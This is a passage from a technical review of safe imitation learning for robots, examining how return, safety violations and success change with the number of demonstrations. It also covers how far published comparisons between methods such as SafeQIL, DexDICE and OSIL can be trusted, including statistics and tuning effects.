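Staging a known hazard takes far fewer drives than waiting for it to occur. If an assistant opens the door with 10% probability on each drive, 29 drives give a 95% chance of recording at least one opening. The engineer then has to remember that doors open more often in the log than in ordinary driving, and staging works only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

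## What happens to reward, violations and success as data grows

In theory, more demonstrations make a robot less likely to reach a state for which it has no example. In experiments on safe imitation, the effect depends on what kind of data is added. With human demonstrations, the results so far are too noisy to tell whether more data helps or harms.

### From 40 to 320 human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL and four other method configurations on 40, 80, 160 and 320 of their keyboard demonstrations. Each set contains all the smaller ones. The tables give the average return, then the average cost and its standard deviation across three seeds.

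| PointGoal1 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 ± 3 | 3.2 / 30 ± 10 | 11.3 / 34 ± 11 | 6.6 / 44 ± 8 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 / 63 ± 10 | 21.8 / 66 ± 11 | 21.4 / 60 ± 10 | 17.5 / 67 ± 3 |
| ICRL, VICRL settings | −0.5 / 43 ± 35 | −5.4 / 22 ± 22 | −7.1 / 7 ± 3 | 0.3 / 46 ± 60 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 ± 11 | 0.4 / 33 ± 14 | 21.1 / 63 ± 14 | 12.8 / 55 ± 29 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 45 ± 19 | 8.4 / 47 ± 19 | 9.7 / 46 ± 9 | 7.2 / 40 ± 11 |
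| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 11.4 / 0 | 11.7 / 0 | 12.4 / 0 |

| CarPush2 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | −0.6 / 57 ± 30 | −3.4 / 58 ± 18 | −2.6 / 100 ± 10 | −1.7 / 77 ± 44 |
| ICRL, own settings | 0.0 / 203 ± 37 | 0.7 / 207 ± 39 | −0.3 / 232 ± 59 | −2.8 / 104 ± 61 |
| ICRL, VICRL settings | 1.2 / 179 ± 61 | 0.8 / 203 ± 30 | −3.2 / 228 ± 90 | 1.1 / 186 ± 34 |
| VICRL | −9.1 / 56 ± 71 | −0.6 / 196 ± 54 | 0.4 / 146 ± 90 | −7.2 / 97 ± 59 |
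| SAC-GAIL | 0.8 / 88 ± 11 | 0.2 / 91 ± 12 | −0.6 / 148 ± 24 | 1.1 / 125 ± 21 |
| Human demonstrator | 7.5 / 0 | 7.9 / 0 | 8.6 / 0 | 9.0 / 0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that nearly all the methods generally get worse as the dataset grows. The figures give this only limited support. Of the ten combinations of method and task, three had both a lower return and a higher cost at 320 demonstrations than at 40. One improved on both measures, though its return barely changed, and the other six improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

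Most of these changes are also small compared with the variation between runs. None of the ten combinations shows a significant change in cost between 40 and 320 demonstrations in a t-test that allows for unequal variances. The two largest changes are in opposite directions. On CarPush2, VICRL's cost rose by 41, while the cost of ICRL with its own settings fell by 99.

The clearest changes appear at 160 demonstrations. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's return more than doubled and almost reached the human's, while its cost stayed at 34, so its cost per point of return fell from 6.5 to 3.0. On CarPush2, SafeQIL's cost rose from 57 to 100 and SAC-GAIL's from 88 to 148. Doubling the data again, to 320 demonstrations, partly reversed all three changes, which would not happen if dataset size had a steady effect.

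More demonstrations did not bring any method close to the human's safety either. Only two of the 40 average costs were below the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used. Both came from ICRL with VICRL's settings on PointGoal1, where its returns were negative.

### Why the trade-off ratio seems to fall

The conclusion that more data harms rests largely on the trade-off ratio, which divides the share of cost removed by the share of return lost. SafeQIL's ratios were:

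| Demonstrations | PointGoal1, from averages | PointGoal1, pessimistic | CarPush2, from averages | CarPush2, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.14 | Unsafe | 0.32 | 0.20 |

On PointGoal1, as the number of demonstrations grows to 160, the ratio computed from averages rises while the pessimistic ratio falls. They differ because the pessimistic ratio adds the standard deviation between runs to the cost. SafeQIL's average cost was the same at 40 and 160 demonstrations, but its standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 10.7.

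Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If costs follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 2.7 is compatible with a true value between about 1.4 and 17. The consistent results at 40 demonstrations may therefore have been luck. If so, the steady fall in the pessimistic ratio up to 160 demonstrations has no meaning.

Both versions report that SafeQIL did worse on PointGoal1 at 320 demonstrations. Even there, it only narrowly counted as "unsafe", with a pessimistic cost of 52.3 compared with 51.4 for SAC, the reward-only baseline.

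The pessimistic ratio doesn't support the claim that the other methods generally get worse with more demonstrations. On CarPush2, the ratio rose between 40 and 320 demonstrations for SAC-GAIL and both versions of ICRL, and stayed the same for VICRL. On PointGoal1, all four counted as unsafe at both 40 and 320 demonstrations. The claim fits best on CarPush2 at 160 demonstrations, where four of the five configurations did worse than at 40.

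The ratio can also improve while safety gets worse. On CarPush2, SAC-GAIL had its best ratio at 320 demonstrations, 1.71 compared with 1.30 at 40, which Papadopoulos and Vouros describe as a recovery. But its cost was 42% higher than at 40. The ratio rose because the return went from 0.8 to 1.1. SAC's return on this task is only 1.5, so that small gain outweighed the extra violations in the ratio.

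### The settings changed along with the data

Papadopoulos and Vouros retuned one setting of each method at each dataset size. This can make a comparison fairer, because a setting that suits 40 demonstrations may not suit 320, but it also means that the setting changed along with the amount of data.

VICRL's retuned setting was the weight of the term that keeps the learned constraint close to its prior. Most actions are permitted under the prior, so a higher weight should give a looser constraint. The table orders VICRL's eight results by this weight instead of by dataset size.

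| Task | Weight | Demonstrations | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.4 | 33 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.2 | 320 | 12.8 | 55 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.6 | 40 | 21.9 | 63 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.7 | 160 | 21.1 | 63 |
| CarPush2 | 0.1 | 40 | −9.1 | 56 |
| CarPush2 | 0.2 | 320 | −7.2 | 97 |
| CarPush2 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 | 146 |
| CarPush2 | 0.6 | 80 | −0.6 | 196 |

In this order, the jumps mostly disappear. On CarPush2, cost rises with the weight, and on PointGoal1 it rises and then levels off. VICRL's apparent collapse at 80 demonstrations on PointGoal1 and its recovery at 160 therefore probably reflect a change from a strict constraint to a loose one. The amount of data may still have had an effect, because the tuning depended on the results at each size.

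With its own settings, ICRL had a weight of 0.7 at the first three dataset sizes on PointGoal1, and its return and cost barely changed. Both were close to those of PPO, which has no constraint, so the extra demonstrations didn't help ICRL find one.

SafeQIL's retuned setting was a penalty on sharp changes in the discriminator's output. On PointGoal1, it was set to 0.01 at 40 demonstrations, 0.05 at 80 and 0.0005 at 160. The hundredfold drop from 80 to 160 could easily change how the method scores states near a hazard, so SafeQIL's doubled return at 160 could come from this setting as much as from the data.

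### Did the demonstrator's habits drift?

Papadopoulos and Vouros blame the decline on the suspected drift in the demonstrator's strategy, which would mean the larger sets contain conflicting actions for similar states.

The demonstrator's returns rose over the course of the drives. On PointGoal1, the averages for the nested sets imply returns of about 11.4 for the first 80 drives, 12.1 for the next 80 and 13.1 for the last 160. On CarPush2, they imply about 7.5 for the first 40, 8.4 for the next 40, and 9.3 for both the next 80 and the last 160. Higher returns don't necessarily mean that the demonstrator's habits changed, because a person can take the same route faster.

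The timing fits only partly. On CarPush2, the demonstrator's return had stopped rising by the last batch, and SafeQIL's cost fell when that batch was added. On PointGoal1, the last batch had the highest returns, but SafeQIL's results got worse.

It is also unclear why conflicting actions would harm these methods so much. They would seriously harm cloning with a squared-error loss, which averages them. But SafeQIL's critic takes the action as an input, so it can learn that two different actions both have a high value. ICRL and VICRL try to learn what is permitted, and two safe ways past an obstacle are both examples of permitted behaviour. In principle, extra safe demonstrations should loosen an overly strict constraint.

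Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that SafeQIL retrieves conflicting upper bounds for similar states. Their tests with 40 demonstrations weaken this explanation, because removing the state matching made no clear difference to return or cost.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is that SafeQIL's networks are too small. Its policy, critics and discriminator each have two hidden layers of 32 units, while DexDICE and OSIL use policies with layers of 256 units. SafeQIL's discriminator for PointGoal1 has only about 3,000 weights. A network that small may fit 40 similar drives well and 320 varied ones poorly, even if the demonstrator's habits never changed.

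The other possible explanation is that SafeQIL is working as its formula specifies. More demonstrations make more states look familiar, and in familiar states the robot gives reward more weight. The familiar region may then spread towards the hazards, because the discriminator's output changes gradually across a boundary. This would explain the higher return and cost on PointGoal1, but not the lower returns on CarPush2.

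A few extra training runs could separate these explanations:

- **Random subsets.** Draw 40 demonstrations at random from all 320. If drift is to blame, policies trained on these should do worse than policies trained on the first 40.
- **Single sessions.** Train on 40 demonstrations from the last session alone. If they work as well as the first 40, the later drives aren't bad in themselves, and mixing sessions may be the problem.
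- **Larger networks.** If the decline disappears with wider layers, the cause was capacity.
- **Action differences.** Find pairs of similar states and check whether actions differ more between sessions than within them. This needs no training at all.

Papadopoulos and Vouros ran none of these tests. They propose giving the policy a memory of recent steps so that it can recognise which habit the demonstrator was following. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide some independent support for memory in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, where policies with memory learned much better from human recordings than policies without it. However, human actions can depend on the past even when habits stay constant, so an improvement from memory wouldn't show that drift had caused the problem.

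### More examples of what to avoid

Performance varies more regularly with the number of trajectories labelled unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues trained OSIL on PointCircle2 with 5, 10, 20 and 50 unsafe trajectories and left the unlabelled data unchanged. Its performance fell gradually as the unsafe set shrank. The comparison methods also learned safe behaviour less well from fewer examples, and OSIL outperformed them all at every size.

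Burnwal and colleagues attribute the decline to poorer coverage of the ways a robot can fail. If one kind of failure makes up a tenth of all unsafe drives, a random sample of five unsafe drives has a 59% chance of not including it, compared with 0.5% for a sample of 50.

PointCircle2 is probably an easy case, because its only danger is crossing a boundary. The robot can cross at different places, speeds and angles, but a room with hazard zones, pillars and moving obstacles has more kinds of failure, so covering them equally well would take more examples. Burnwal and colleagues didn't repeat the test on such a task.

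They also varied the size of the unlabelled set on PointCircle2, using 100, 200, 500 or all 673 suitable trajectories, and kept the number of unsafe trajectories at 50. Performance again fell gradually with less data. OSIL copies actions from the unlabelled set and trains its cost critic on it, so a smaller set gives it fewer safe actions to copy and fewer states in which to estimate future cost.

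These tests have two advantages over the human one. They draw trajectories from a fixed collection made by computer policies, so the larger sets don't include habits that a demonstrator developed later, and they use five seeds instead of three. But both sweeps cover a single task, and the largest sets still performed best, so the tests don't show where extra data stops helping.

### How few cautious and fast demonstrations are enough?

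Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE with very small labelled sets on two Circle tasks and four velocity tasks. To control the data, they trained four kinds of policy for each task: safe and fast, safe and mediocre, unsafe and fast, and unsafe and mediocre. The mediocre policies had about half the return of the fast ones. The cautious set mixed trajectories from the two safe kinds, the fast set mixed trajectories from the two fast kinds, and the 2,000 unlabelled trajectories came from all four.

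They then varied one labelled set from 2 to 20 trajectories while the other stayed at 10. Averaged over the six tasks, DexDICE met the cost limit and had the highest return of the safe methods at every size except two cautious demonstrations, which were too few for it to estimate the safe region reliably.

An error in the labelled cautious set affects safety because that set defines where the policy may go, while a shortage in the labelled fast set should mainly reduce return, since it determines which of the permitted actions the policy prefers. DexDICE and the version of DemoDICE trained on unlabelled data both improved smoothly with more fast demonstrations. The two cloning methods that filter the data first did not improve smoothly, presumably because filtering an already small fast set leaves very little to clone.

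DexDICE needs only a few labelled trajectories because it also has 2,000 unlabelled ones, from which it learns how the environment responds to actions. Its success with six or ten cautious demonstrations therefore doesn't mean that six or ten recordings in total would be enough.

### Quality can matter more than quantity

In a second set of tests, Seo and colleagues kept both labelled sets at 20 trajectories and varied the share that were both safe and fast from 5% to 95%. The comparison methods got much worse as this share fell. DexDICE stayed safe with high returns except when only 5% of the fast set (one trajectory in 20) was safe, where the fast demonstrator does very little that the cautious one would also do.

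Seo and colleagues tested an even harder case on recorded DSRL data. They counted a trajectory as fast only if it had a higher return than every safe trajectory, so all ten fast demonstrations were unsafe. DexDICE still met the cost limit on four of six tasks, with normalised costs from 0.07 to 0.78, but exceeded it on Hopper (1.81) and HalfCheetah (1.56). It can succeed with such data because it selects steps rather than whole trajectories, and an unsafe trajectory may contain many safe steps.

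The main benchmark results suggest a similar but weak pattern. DexDICE exceeded the limit on three of the nine tasks where fewer than a tenth of the fast trajectories were safe, and on four of the other 29 tasks. On PointCircle1, only 3% of the fast trajectories were safe, yet DexDICE's cost was 0.27, so the share of safe trajectories is a poor predictor for any one task.

Errors in the cautious set seem more dangerous, because DexDICE uses that set to define safety. Seo and colleagues replaced some of the 200 cautious demonstrations on PointCircle1 with unsafe ones. With moderate replacement, DexDICE kept a high return and a low cost, as did DemoDICE trained on the cautious data, while the other methods got much worse.

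This robustness is surprising because, with the setting that Seo and colleagues used, DexDICE rejects fewer than 1% of the cautious set's steps. If 5% of those steps are unsafe, it must accept at least four fifths of the unsafe ones, so the classifier's threshold can't fully explain the good result. The accepted unsafe steps may receive little weight because they are rare in the fast demonstrations, or because they lead to states with low weights. An engineer should not rely on this happening on another task.

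### Why different kinds of data act differently

The studies don't contradict one another, because each kind of recording answers a different question for the learner.

| What engineers add | What the learner gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations | More places and actions that count as acceptable | The acceptable region spreads into unsafe states, or new drives conflict with old ones |
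| Unsafe-labelled trajectories | More kinds of failure to avoid | Harmless behaviour that is common in failures looks dangerous |
| Unlabelled trajectories | More actions to copy and more evidence of how the environment responds | The mixture becomes less safe or less skilled |
| Fast demonstrations | A clearer picture of good task performance | Very little of the fast behaviour is safe |

Safe demonstrations are the only kind of data in the table that mainly expands what the robot is allowed to do. Adding them can therefore raise the return of an overly cautious method without making it less safe. They may not help if the method already lets the robot into dangerous places, because none of them shows what happens there. Unsafe-labelled trajectories do show this, which would explain why adding them improves safety more reliably.

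The effect of adding unlabelled data depends on how much of it is safe. Suppose a log has 200 drives, half of them safe, and an engineer adds 200 unsafe drives. The safe share falls from 50% to 25%. Plain cloning will then copy unsafe behaviour more often, and the average difference in cost that SafeMIL learns from will halve. The larger sets in the OSIL tests came from the same collection, which avoids this problem.

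### Success in robot manipulation

None of these studies shows how success changes with the amount of data. The simulated tests report return and cost, and Seo and colleagues measured success on their mobile robot with only one dataset. Most of the evidence on success comes from robot arms.

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested policies in more than 15,000 runs on real robots. Performance in new environments and with new objects followed roughly a *power law* in the number of training environments and objects, meaning that each doubling of that number changes the result by the same factor. For example, if the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, going from 8 environments to 32 halves it, and halving it again takes 128.

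Lin and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations mattered much less than their variety. Once they had enough demonstrations for each environment or object, additional ones helped little. Four people collected varied data in one afternoon, and policies trained on it for two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with unfamiliar objects.

This may also help explain the results with human demonstrations in Safety Gymnasium. PointGoal1 changes its layout in every episode, so new drives add variety. But all 320 drives come from one person, who stays well away from the hazards. They add little variety where the robot most needs it, at the edges of the hazards and after a mistake.

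Mandlekar and colleagues compared smaller and larger parts of their datasets in simulation. More demonstrations helped most on the harder tasks, while simple tasks needed only a fraction of the data. The researchers also found that recordings by several people of differing skill were harder to learn from than recordings by one skilled operator, so a larger dataset from more people is not necessarily better.

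Neither study measured safety violations, and success can rise without violations falling. In an invented example, a wheeled robot trained on 50 demonstrations reaches its goal in 60% of runs and enters a hazard zone in 10%. Most of its failures are stalls in open space. With 200 demonstrations it stalls less often and reaches the goal in 95% of runs, but it also passes the hazards more often and enters one in 15%. The extra data has improved success and return but made the robot less safe. Researchers who measured only success would recommend the larger dataset without reporting the extra violations.

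### How to run a data-size study

An engineer can use the data already collected to test whether more recordings will help. The following procedure avoids the main problems described above.

1. **Record where each demonstration came from.** Store the date, session, operator and room layout. Without this information, it is impossible to separate the effect of quantity from that of drift.

2. **Build nested subsets in random order.** Shuffle all the demonstrations and take the first 40, 80, 160 and 320, so that each set contains the smaller ones. Repeat with several shuffles, because one set of 40 may be unusually good. If the data have labels, shuffle within each group so that the mixture stays the same, and vary only one group at a time.

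3. **Build a second series in order of collection.** Compare it with the shuffled series at the same sizes. If the first 40 drives give better policies than a random 40, the later sessions differ in some way that matters. The two series are identical at full size, so the comparison has to use the smaller sets.

4. **Decide how to treat the settings.** The simplest choice is to fix them in advance. Otherwise, tune them at every size with the same number of attempts, and train new policies with different seeds for the final results. It is worth also reporting one series with fixed settings, to show how much of the change comes from tuning.

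5. **Decide how long to train.** With 1,000-step episodes and 256 steps per update, 100,000 updates go through 40 demonstrations 640 times but through 320 only 80 times. Keeping the number of passes at 640 would take 800,000 updates. Neither choice is right in every case, so the largest set should have both. If only the longer training improves the result, the policy needed more training, not more data. For methods that practise in the environment, keep the amount of practice fixed and change only the number of updates.

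6. **Train enough policies.** If the standard deviation of cost between runs is 10, as it roughly was for SafeQIL on the larger PointGoal1 sets, detecting a difference of 10 takes about 17 runs at each size for an 80% chance of success. Three runs can reveal only very large effects.

7. **Measure success, return and violations in the same test episodes.** Use the same starting positions and layouts for every policy. For violations, report the average cost, the share of episodes with any violation and the average cost of the worst episodes. Define success before the test, and state whether a run with a violation can count as one.

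8. **Include conditions that the demonstrations don't cover well.** For example, run the robot faster than the demonstrator did, or start it close to a hazard. A policy can reach perfect success in ordinary conditions while still failing in these.

The number of test episodes matters as much as the number of training runs. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 episodes for each policy. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation takes 299 episodes with no violations. These tests are quick in a simulator, but on a real robot they may take longer than recording the demonstrations.

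The results can guide what to record next. If all three measures are still improving at the largest dataset size, recording more of the same data is reasonable. If success has levelled off but violations continue, the robot probably needs labelled failures or recoveries from dangerous states instead of more ordinary drives. If the random series improves steadily while the chronological one gets worse after a certain session, the engineer should look at that session before recording anything else.

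## How far published comparisons between methods can be trusted

After deciding what data to record, an engineer still has to choose a method, usually from results tables published by the inventors of one of the methods. The checks below cover what each method received first and the statistics second, because extra training runs can't fix an unequal comparison.

### What each method receives

| Method | Task reward | Practice steps in the environment | Labelled unsafe examples | Cost labels |
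|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL, own settings | Yes | 500,000 | No | No |
| ICRL and VICRL, VICRL's settings | Yes | 3 million | No | No |
| SafeQIL | Yes | 1 million | No | No |
| SAC-GAIL | No | 1 million | No | No |
| SafeDICE, SafeMIL, OSIL | No | None | Yes | No |
| DexDICE, DemoDICE | No | None | No, but separate cautious and fast examples | No |
| CDT, COptiDICE | Yes | None | Not needed | At every step |

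The step counts come from the SafeQIL study, where Papadopoulos and Vouros gave the imitation methods the same demonstrations but different amounts of practice. The counts leave out the episodes that ICRL and VICRL recorded to update their constraints.

ICRL received half as much training as SafeQIL when run with ICRL's own settings, and three times as much when run with VICRL's. SafeQIL had a lower average cost than both versions on all four tasks, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain its advantage over ICRL.

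The comparison with SAC-GAIL is unequal in a different way, because only SafeQIL receives the task reward. SAC-GAIL still had the higher average return on three of the four tasks, although the runs varied too much to be sure about any one of them. This is stronger evidence for SAC-GAIL than if both methods had received the reward.

### Estimated labels in place of measured ones

Seo and colleagues tried to give each method equal access to information in their DexDICE experiments. Among the comparison methods, CDT and TraC normally need reward and cost labels at every step, and FISOR-IL needs cost labels. To supply these labels, the researchers trained the same two kinds of classifier that DexDICE uses, one for fast driving and one for cautious driving, and converted the classifiers' scores to 0 or 1.

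Each cell shows the number of tasks within the cost limit, then the average normalised return.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR-IL | 3 of 21 / 0.58 | 1 of 8 / 0.60 | 0 of 9 / 0.62 |
| CDT | 7 of 21 / 0.43 | 4 of 8 / 0.44 | 9 of 9 / 0.23 |
| TraC | 14 of 21 / 0.19 | 6 of 8 / 0.35 | 9 of 9 / 0.23 |
| DexDICE | 17 of 21 / 0.37 | 7 of 8 / 0.59 | 7 of 9 / 0.50 |

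In its own paper, CDT met the limit on all five tasks using measured labels. Those were different tests, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but errors in them could make a method too cautious. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of safe steps, a 1,000-step drive with no violations appears to cost 30, which is over a limit of 20. A method that relies on this figure will avoid harmless behaviour. On MetaDrive, CDT and TraC used only 4% of the permitted cost on average, which suggests that their labels flagged too many safe steps.

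The methods also did not receive quite the same information. DexDICE uses the fast-driving classifier's score directly, so it can distinguish a step that looks slightly fast from one that looks very fast. The other methods received only a 0 or a 1 for each step.

The experiment therefore shows that, for an engineer who has cautious, fast and unlabelled drives but no measured rewards or costs, DexDICE is a better choice than estimating those labels and passing them to these three algorithms. It doesn't show that DexDICE would beat CDT or TraC in a project that records the real rewards and costs.

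### How the researchers built the data

In Jang and colleagues' tests, SafeDICE had a lower average cost than plain cloning on all five tasks, but in the OSIL experiments it did about as badly as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest this is because their unlabelled data included trajectories of intermediate cost, which SafeDICE assumes are absent.

SafeMIL experiments by the same researchers, Burnwal and colleagues, provide a check on this explanation. They left out the trajectories of intermediate cost, so the data fitted SafeDICE's assumption much better. The table shows the average cost relative to the reference policy's, with 95% confidence intervals.

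| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d velocity | 14.7 ± 4.4 | 6.9 ± 4.9 |
| Swimmer velocity | 89.8 ± 27.1 | 142.6 ± 38.7 |
| Ant velocity | 38.5 ± 6.3 | 41.0 ± 8.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 ± 8.8 | 65.4 ± 7.7 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 ± 1.8 | 11.1 ± 2.0 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 ± 10.8 | −11.1 ± 5.0 |

SafeDICE was about level with plain cloning or worse on four of the six tasks, so intermediate costs can't be the whole explanation.

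The number of policies behind the data may also matter. Jang and colleagues used one safe agent and one unsafe agent per task, so a classifier could recognise the unsafe agent from any habit of movement, even a harmless one. The DSRL trajectories come from many policies, and a safe trajectory may look much like an unsafe one until the violation. The original SafeDICE experiments also used at least 2,000 unlabelled trajectories, at least ten times as many as the SafeMIL experiments. The OSIL study varied the amount of unlabelled data on its own, but only on PointCircle2 and only up to 673 trajectories. Testing SafeDICE on data from two policies and then from many, with everything else unchanged, would show whether the number of policies matters.

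A reliable comparison also depends on implementing the comparison method correctly. SafeMIL and OSIL both print SafeDICE's training objective in their appendices without the term $-\nu(s)$. Without this term, lowering $\nu$ by 1 in every state lowers the objective by 1, so the objective has no minimum. OSIL used the original SafeDICE code in its experiments, so the omission is probably a misprint, but only checking the code would confirm this.

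### What a score of zero stands for

SafeMIL's cost is a median of 3.7 times better than the best comparison method's, and OSIL's is nearly 2.8 times better. Both figures cover the same six tasks, but they don't show that SafeMIL is safer than OSIL.

Each study subtracts a reference policy's cost before comparing, so the improvement on one task is

$$\frac{C_{\text{other}}-C_{\text{ref}}}{C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

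This ratio depends heavily on the reference policy's cost, as SafeMIL's result on Ant showed, and the two studies use different reference policies. SafeMIL uses COptiDICE, and OSIL uses CDT. OSIL also divides by the distance between CDT's cost and the maximum cost, which cancels out on a single task but changes how much each task counts in an average.

The two studies also combine the tasks differently. OSIL's figure comes from scores averaged over all six tasks, while SafeMIL's is the median of six separate improvements: 29.9, 6.0, 5.5, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean of these improvements is 7.3 and their geometric mean is 2.2, so the same results could give a much larger or smaller figure.

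The 0.5 is for PointButton1, where the costs relative to the reference are −10.3 for SafeMIL and −15.4 for the best comparison method. Dividing −15.4 by −10.3 gives 1.5, which would wrongly suggest that SafeMIL was safer. Ratios are meaningless once a cost falls below the reference. The median is 3.7 with either value, so the problem can't be seen from the median.

The two studies also used different data. On Walker2d, the unsafe examples had an average cost of 325 in the SafeMIL study and 616 in the OSIL study. To rank the two methods, someone would have to run both on the same data and publish the raw costs.

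Reference policies can also be poor. Burnwal and colleagues describe COptiDICE as representing the best achievable combination of high reward and low cost, but all five imitation methods earned at least 46% more return than COptiDICE on PointGoal1 and had a lower average cost on PointButton1.

A similar problem arises when methods build on different reinforcement learning algorithms. Papadopoulos and Vouros compare every method with SAC, but ICRL uses PPO. On CarButton1, ICRL with its own settings had a cost 26% lower than SAC's and 52% lower than that of PPO with the same settings. The comparison with PPO is better evidence of whether the learned constraint helped, but ICRL's runs varied so much that neither percentage is reliable. An engineer choosing a finished policy needs the raw cost, which was 222, far above a limit of 25.

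### How much tuning each method had

In the SafeQIL study, the comparison methods had at least as many recorded tuning attempts as SafeQIL, the new method. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried three full configurations of ICRL and nine of VICRL on PointGoal1, then chose among eight values of one setting on each task. For SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL, they tried six distinct values of one setting each.

These counts leave out the work of designing SafeQIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros gave it a separate loss on demonstrations partly because that did better in preliminary experiments, and they don't say how many other versions they tried. They also chose the VICRL configuration using PointGoal1 alone and then used it for the Car tasks, so VICRL's poor returns there may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

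Picking the best of several settings also favors lucky results. If eight settings are equally good and each three-run average has a standard error of 5.8, the lowest of the eight average costs will be about 8 points below the true cost. With six settings, it will be about 7 points below. Training new policies with the chosen setting removes this bias, but Papadopoulos and Vouros don't say whether their final results come from new runs.

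Tuning on test results can matter a lot. With it, DexDICE met the cost limit on 36 tasks instead of 31.

Other studies divided the tuning effort differently. Jang and colleagues searched for good settings for two comparison methods, while SafeDICE sets its mixture share automatically, so the search favoured its competitors. Burnwal and colleagues used the same learning rate and policy network for every method, although one learning rate may not suit every algorithm. They also gave SafeMIL and OSIL different settings for velocity and navigation tasks, but used the same settings on both for the other methods.

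### Could chance explain the difference?

In the mobile-robot test, DexDICE succeeded in ten runs out of ten and DemoDICE in eight. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If two failures fall at random among 20 runs, the probability that both belong to the same method is

$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{20}{2}}=2\times\frac{45}{190}\approx0.47.$$

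With ten runs each, a gap as large as 100% versus 80% would appear almost half the time even if the two methods were equally reliable. Cloning with a filter succeeded in six of its ten runs, and comparing it with DexDICE gives a p-value of 0.09. With so few runs, a method that never fails differs significantly from another only if the other fails at least five times. If the success rates stayed at 100% and 80%, 30 runs each would give a p-value of about 0.02.

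Ten successes in ten trials also leave a lot of uncertainty about DexDICE's failure rate. A policy that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the result rules out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

DexDICE also had no violations in about 1,690 time steps. If these steps were independent, the true violation rate would be below 0.18% with 95% confidence. But successive steps of one drive are closely related, so the sample is effectively ten drives. Counting the drives with any violation would make a better test than counting successes. If DemoDICE had come too close to an obstacle in eight of its ten drives and DexDICE in none, the p-value would be 0.0007.

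In simulation, test episodes are cheap and training runs are expensive. The standard error of an average cost is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{kn}},$$

where $k$ is the number of training runs, $n$ is the number of test episodes for each, and the two $\sigma$ terms measure the variation between runs and between episodes. Suppose these are 10 and 40. Three runs with 40 episodes each give a standard error of 6.8. Ten times as many episodes reduce it only to 5.9, while spreading the original 120 episodes over 12 training runs reduces it to 4.7.

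The number after a ± sign also means different things in different papers. Papadopoulos and Vouros report standard deviations, Jang and colleagues plot standard errors, and Burnwal and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals. For five runs with a standard deviation of 10, the number would be 10, 4.5 or 12.4 respectively. Burnwal and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times, which makes the intervals too narrow when there are only five runs. In the example above, resampling the five run averages would give about 7.8 instead of 12.4.

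On each task, Seo and colleagues count as best the safe method with the highest return and any other safe method within one standard error of it. If two methods are equally good and have the same standard error, their results will differ by more than one standard error about 48% of the time. DexDICE's lead over DemoDICE trained on cautious data, 19 tasks to 9, is too large to dismiss for this reason, but many of the individual wins may be luck.

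### Measuring the worst cases

Average cost can hide rare disasters, so some studies also report the average cost of the worst episodes. This figure depends on what share of episodes is counted as the worst. If a policy has no cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other five, its average cost is 10 over all episodes, 50 over the worst 20%, and 100 over the worst 10%.

The number of test episodes matters too. Jang and colleagues tested each policy in 500 episodes, so their worst 10% contains 50 episodes. Burnwal and colleagues used 50 episodes, so their worst 20% contains only ten. A hazard as rare as the door that opens once in 500 episodes would usually not occur in a test of 50.

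Burnwal and colleagues also describe subtracting the reference policy's average cost from the worst-case figure. On PointGoal1, SafeMIL's worst runs were 40.7 above that average. The reference policy also has bad episodes, so the gap between SafeMIL's worst runs and the reference policy's worst runs may be much smaller than 40.7.

### Stopping a trial early

Robot trials are slow, so researchers may check the results as they come in and stop once the difference looks significant. This makes a false positive more likely. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Testing after each of five equal batches raises that to about 14%, and testing after each of ten raises it to about 19%.

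Researchers can fix the number of runs in advance, which is the simplest solution, or use a *sequential test*, which stays valid however often they check the results. One version runs the old and new policies in pairs, both from the same starting position, and ignores pairs in which both succeed or both fail. The evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.6 when only the new policy succeeds and by 0.4 when only the old one does. The trial stops if the score reaches 20.

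If the policies are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the score does not rise on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the robot trials had used this test, DexDICE's two extra successes would have given a score of $1.6^2=2.56$. Reaching 20 would take seven pairs in which only DexDICE succeeds and none in which only DemoDICE does. If DexDICE never failed and DemoDICE failed a fifth of the time, that would take about 35 pairs on average.

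### A different limit, a different winner

In their DSRL benchmark, Liu and colleagues assess methods by safety first and reward second. This is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on the cost limit. The table applies different limits to the five imitation configurations that Papadopoulos and Vouros tested on PointCircle2.

| Cost limit | Configurations within the limit | Highest return among them |
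|---|---|---|
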